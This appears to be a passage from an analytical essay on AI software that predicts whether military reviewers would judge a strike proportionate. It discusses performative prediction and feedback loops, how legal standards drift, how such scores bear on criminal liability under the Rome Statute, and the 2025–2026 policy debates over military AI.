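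These designs lose the gain in merit from selecting the best-scoring of 20 plans. An army can recover much of it by first choosing a plan based on expected harm and military advantage, then running the forecast once. The remaining drawback is the delay when the software flags a lawful strike. This delay matters little if the staff have three days to plan, but if rockets are already in the air and there are four minutes to decide, commanders may start to ignore the flags.

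## How forecasts change later review and who stays responsible

A forecast can change the findings it is meant to predict, even if planners never try to game it. A commander who sees a low score may call off the strike, and then nobody reviews it. An investigator who finds a high score in the file may be more inclined to approve the strike. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences its own target. In the paper's example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

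Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that made it wrong. A forecast of a traffic jam can turn out wrong in the same way if it leads drivers to avoid the road. Later scholars showed that a forecast can in principle match the outcome it causes if outcomes change smoothly with the forecast.

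A forecast of whether reviewers will approve a strike could prevent the outcome it predicts or help bring it about. If the apartment-block strike got a low score, the commander might switch to a smaller bomb, and reviewers might approve the new plan. A high score might reassure reviewers who had doubts and so lead them to approve the strike.

### From forecast to training data and back

An army that used predicted approval for years would repeat a cycle, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes for predictive models in general:

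1. Developers train a model on past findings.
2. Commanders use its scores to decide which attacks to launch, and how.
3. Staff store each score in the targeting file.
4. Reviewers read the file, including the score, and make new findings.
5. Developers retrain the model on those findings.

When commanders cancel low-scoring strikes, they also keep them out of the training data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar problem with a model used to decide which patients may use a machine that adds oxygen to the blood. If the model gives some transplant patients less than a 10 per cent chance of survival, doctors stop offering them the machine. The machine may later improve enough to save many such patients, but no new record would show this. Similarly, an army that always cancelled strikes on occupied buildings would not learn that reviewers had come to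 accept some of these strikes when they were carried out with more precise weapons.

If the model wrongly predicts that a strike will be judged proportionate, the error is easier to find than the opposite one, because the strike goes ahead and someone can review it. But reviewers can correct the model only if they judge independently of it.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the effect of influence with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. The same arithmetic works for reviewers. Suppose they would approve 60 per cent of strikes like the one on the apartment block from the rest of the file, but a score above 0.5 makes them more lenient and a score below 0.5 makes them harsher:

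approval rate = 0.6 + 0.3 × (score − 0.5)

A score of 0.6 raises the approval rate from 60 to 63 per cent. Developers retrain the model, which now gives such strikes 0.63, and the rate rises to 63.9 per cent. With repeated retraining, the rate settles at about 64.3 per cent, and the model stops changing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. It is perfectly calibrated, although reviewers who had not seen the scores would approve only 60 per cent of these strikes. If the score had twice as much influence (0.6 instead of 0.3), the rate would settle at 75 per cent.

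Developers who chose the model with the smallest average squared error after deployment would get a different answer. With the original influence of 0.3, that model gives these strikes a score of 0.75, and reviewers approve 67.5 per cent. The score is higher than the approval rate, but it leads reviewers to agree with each other more often, which makes their decisions easier to predict.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that developers can always find well-calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react to them. He also shows that well-calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. Suppose reviewers follow the score closely, approving strikes at a rate one percentage point above it if it is 0.5 or less and one point below it otherwise. A model that uses no information about the strike can then be almost perfectly calibrated by switching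 at random between 0.5 and a number slightly above it, though its scores are useless to the commander. Such a model can instead be right 99 per cent of the time by always predicting 1.

A model can even look accurate because it does harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues found in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025). They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most. Those patients die sooner as a result, which makes the model better at separating patients who survive from those who don't.

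Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions, because it has not changed any outcomes. Suppose a model takes only the target and the building as inputs, and its score of 0.6 prompts commanders to choose smaller bombs. If reviewers then approve 90 per cent of the strikes, the forecast was useful but is badly calibrated. A model that also takes the bomb as an input could score the revised plan and stay calibrated. With either model, the army would have to count civilian deaths to find out whether the software helped.

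*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes, as a partial remedy, giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. An army could record which reviewers had seen a score and give their findings less weight in training. This would shrink an already small supply of labels. It would also fail once every reviewer saw the scores, so the army would have to hide them from at least some reviewers.

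### Vestner's argument that the law will become more mechanical

Reviewers might also follow scores because the legal standard is a reasonable commander who makes reasonable use of the information available. Once an army issues forecasting software to every headquarters, the score is part of that information, and a commander who ignores it may look careless. After enough cases, reviewers might ask only whether the score was above the army's cut-off.

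Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects military AI to make targeting more mechanical (*mechanisation*) and its rules more definite (*objectivisation*). Software needs precise instructions, so armies have to turn loosely worded rules into numbers. He thinks the reasonable commander standard will probably shift towards statistical certainty at levels that armies set in advance.

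One of Vestner's examples is the rule on doubt. An army might decide that it has no legal doubt about a target once it is 80 per cent certain that the object contributes to military action. In another example, an army might class a precaution as infeasible if it has less than a 20 per cent chance of preventing harm and conflicts sharply with military needs. Masahiro Kurosaki has suggested that such numbers could form a special law of targeting for computers. Vestner finds it more plausible that they will spread to decisions made without AI, because one set of definitions is simpler for an army to use. Allies who fight together would then compare their numbers and might adopt common ones.

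The argument is convincing for doubt, because doubt is already a matter of probability and an army can later check how many of its suspected command posts were real. It is harder to apply to "excessive". Vestner cites the weighting model by Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues as a clear case of quantification, but experts have not agreed on the conversion rate such a model needs. Two armies using different rates would both be objective in Vestner's sense, yet one might approve the apartment-block strike and the other reject it.

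Vestner expects the law to become clearer because states will have to specify carefully how they apply it. His argument fits a model trained on past findings even less well, because its developers can skip that step. Their software will return a score such as 0.7 even if no one has decided how many deaths would be excessive.

Software settings also cannot change the treaty. States can develop a treaty's meaning through practice that establishes their agreement, but a secret number in one army's software does not establish agreement. The 2023 US *Law of War Manual* cautions that assessing excessiveness "does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis". Vestner accepts that the wording of the rules may stay the same. He is predicting how armies will apply them, and he may well be right about that.

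### When reviewers agree on a worse standard

The five officers described earlier had limits of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 civilian deaths for a strike on the command post. If the staff expected ten deaths, two of the five would approve. If years of working with the same software brought all five to a limit of 12, they would all approve the strike, though most of them would once have rejected it. They would agree just as completely if the software had brought them all to a limit of 5, but they would all reject the strike.

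Consistency helps commanders plan and makes residents' safety depend less on which officer is on duty. But agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their shared limit is a good one. To detect drift in that limit, an army could give the same old files every year to its regular reviewers and to new ones who have never used the software. If only the regular reviewers became more lenient, the software would be a likely cause, whereas a change in both groups might reflect a change in the law or public opinion.

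Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that civilian protection will decline as states accept less human judgment and treat probabilities as substitutes for legal assessment. That is plausible where the attacking army chooses the software, the cut-off and the reviewers. But Human Rights Watch offers no measurement of such a decline, and an army that wanted to avoid criticism could set a strict cut-off.

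Old labels can also freeze a standard that ought to change. Suppose reviewers begin to count deaths caused by power failures, and their approval of strikes on power stations falls from 80 to 40 per cent. A model trained on 900 old findings and 100 new ones would still predict

(900 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.76

After five years with 100 new findings a year, the model would predict 0.66. Developers could discard the old findings, but that would leave very few. Courts also rely on old decisions, but a court can explain in a single judgment why an earlier approach was wrong, and military lawyers can tell commanders about it the next morning.

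Civilians are sometimes safer when a model's forecasts change slowly. If a government pressed its investigators to be more lenient during a war, a model trained on peacetime reviews would keep applying the stricter standard for a while.

### A favourable forecast as a defence

Suppose the apartment-block strike scores 0.9, the commander orders it, and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court later bring a charge of disproportionate attack. Part 3 of the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Article 30 defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused only if it removes the mental element of the crime. A mistake of law can also excuse the accused if it removes that element, but a mistake about whether the conduct is a crime normally does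 not.

If the software had wrongly reported that the building was empty and the commander had believed it, that would be a mistake of fact, because the commander would not have known that civilians would die. German prosecutors closed the case against Colonel Klein for a similar reason. But a score of 0.9 forecasts a legal opinion, so a commander who relied on it while knowing that about six residents would die was not mistaken about the facts of the attack. For most crimes, "the software predicted that a court would approve" would fail as a defence.

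The crime of disproportionate attack is unusual because a footnote to its elements requires the accused to have made a value judgment about whether the harm would be excessive. Judges must evaluate that judgment using the information the accused had at the time. On one reading, prosecutors must prove that the commander personally concluded that the harm would be clearly excessive. A high predicted chance that the attack would be judged lawful would then help the defence, because it makes the commander's honest belief in the attack's legality more credible. On a stricter reading, a commander who knew the likely deaths and the value of the target cannot escape conviction by declining to compare them.

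The stricter reading makes more sense, since the lenient one would reward commanders for leaving the comparison to a machine. But Article 22 requires judges to resolve ambiguity in the definition of a crime in favour of the accused, so they could adopt the lenient reading.

How strongly a score supports good faith also depends on how the staff obtained it. Suppose software gives a favourable score to 90 per cent of the plans that commanders honestly consider lawful and 20 per cent of those they know to be excessive. An honest commander is then 4.5 times as likely as a dishonest one to get a favourable score. If both can submit five independently worded descriptions and keep the best result, nearly every honest commander will get a favourable score, but so will 67 per cent of the dishonest ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. A court would therefore need the log of every query.

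Reviewers would also need to know what the staff entered into the software. If the commander expected six deaths and told the software two, the false entry would be evidence of guilt. A forecast of what the army's own investigators would find is weak evidence of whether the commander expected an international court to approve of the attack.

Even if the court acquitted the commander, the state could still be responsible for the attack, because Article 25 does not affect states' responsibility under international law.

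### An ignored warning as proof of knowledge

If the score is 0.1 and the commander attacks anyway, a prosecutor could use the score to show that the commander was warned, but the warning doesn't prove that the commander knew the attack would be excessive. Suppose software checks 1,000 plans, of which 50 are excessive. It flags 40 of those and mistakenly flags 95 of the other 950, so 40 of its 135 warnings, or about 30 per cent, are correct. A commander who knew this record could reasonably doubt any one warning.

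A warning that gives reasons is much stronger evidence of what the commander knew than a warning without them. If the screen showed that the occupancy data were three weeks old and that fifteen people might die, the commander would find it hard to deny knowing this. The commander could still have good reasons to proceed. Perhaps the software used an outdated estimate of the command post's military value, and the staff had since learned that the post was about to direct a large rocket attack. A note written before the strike would support that explanation far better than testimony years later.

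A 30 per cent chance that an attack is excessive does not prove criminal knowledge, but a reasonable commander with three days to plan would reassess the attack. Failing to do so could count against the army in a review even if no court could convict anyone.

If prosecutors can use the software's warnings as evidence, officers also have a reason not to run it. An army could prevent this by running the software automatically on every plan and saving each result, whether or not anyone opened it. Prosecutors would then need separate proof that the commander had seen the warning.

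Warnings may matter more for senior officers. Under Article 28, military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they knew about the crimes, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. A general whose dashboard shows one unit repeatedly attacking despite scores below 0.2 has a reason to investigate. The general would be liable under this article only if the subordinates had committed crimes, so a subordinate's honest mistake could protect both of them. The test is harder to meet for civilian superiors, such as ministers, because prosecutors must show that the superior knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

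Commanders cannot shift the blame to the program, since the court tries only natural persons. The program's recommendation is also not an order from a superior. But an army might order its officers to attack whenever the program's score exceeds 0.8. Under Article 33, an officer who obeyed could use that order as a defense only if the law required obedience, the officer did not know the order was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An order to destroy a village because of one sniper would be manifestly unlawful whatever the score, so the officer could not use it as a defense.

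### Whether a score can do the weighing

Commanders routinely rely on other people's work. An engineer estimates the chance that the building will collapse, an analyst estimates how many people are at home, and a lawyer advises on the rule. The commander must still decide whether the expected deaths are excessive. According to Corn, compliance depends on the judgment of the person who decides to launch the attack, in the circumstances at that moment. A score predicts how someone else would judge the attack, so a commander who relies on it alone has not made his or her own judgment.

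A reviewer could test this by asking the commander to explain, without mentioning the score, why six deaths were acceptable to stop these rocket teams. A commander who can't answer has probably left the weighing to the software, but one who can may have used the forecast properly, as a check.

The main difficulty is that a commander with rockets in the air and four minutes to decide may have time to see little more than the forecast score. Human Rights Watch distinguishes time pressure caused by events from time pressure an army creates for itself, and argues that an army that speeds up its own attacks with AI cannot then claim it lacked time for precautions. The distinction is sound, but hard to apply when both sides are using AI to attack faster.

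### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that governments and other groups met in Geneva in June 2026 for three days of informal exchanges on military AI, the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices. The Netherlands and South Korea led the resolution behind the meeting. In *Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, the Dutch government proposed opening it to industry, academics and civil society as well as states. States could discuss existing and proposed norms, but the mandate published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, provided only for a factual summary afterwards. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) says the talks could lead to a single permanent forum, but notes that the great powers were reluctant to make rules together.

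States have agreed on little. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of the 80 states represented at a separate summit in A Coruña, Spain, earlier in 2026 signed its recommendations. The United States did not sign. One recommendation was to document decisions so that others can trace who was accountable. For predicted approval, this would mean keeping the query logs and original estimates that a court would need.

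The ICRC accepts that software can inform decisions on the use of force, but holds that humans must make the legal assessments IHL requires. On that view, a commander may consult an estimate of civilian deaths, and perhaps a forecast of whether reviewers would approve the attack, but may not treat either as the legal assessment.

Human Rights Watch goes further and wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states ensure, among other things, that people meaningfully control these systems, can explain and trace their outputs, and can keep up with their speed. Until then, a commander could not base an attack on a high score. A drawback is that the moratorium would also cover software that estimates occupancy or blast damage, and some of that software might prevent deaths. Human Rights Watch replies that armies are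 fielding systems before anyone has tested them properly, and that they should not be tested in battle.

American policy favours rapid adoption. In January 2026 the Pentagon published a strategy called *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*. In the war with Iran that began the next month, US forces reportedly used Maven Smart System together with Anthropic's Claude to help select munitions as well as targets. According to Human Rights Watch, which collected these reports, senior officials credited AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale, while some critics blamed over-reliance on it for targeting errors and civilian casualties. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it does not apply to a program that only scores a plan.

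Some scholars see a larger role for such tools. Deeks would let algorithms supply predictions to military lawyers, and Marco Sassòli argued in 2014 that using AI could clarify IHL. Vestner points to programs that simulate a weapon's effects many times or use the types of vehicle in an area to estimate how many civilians are there. He does not think that relying more on numbers must make targeting less humane, as long as armies keep human dignity among their aims. His best examples estimate harm or compare precautions, so an army could adopt them without having software predict what a reviewing body would call excessive.
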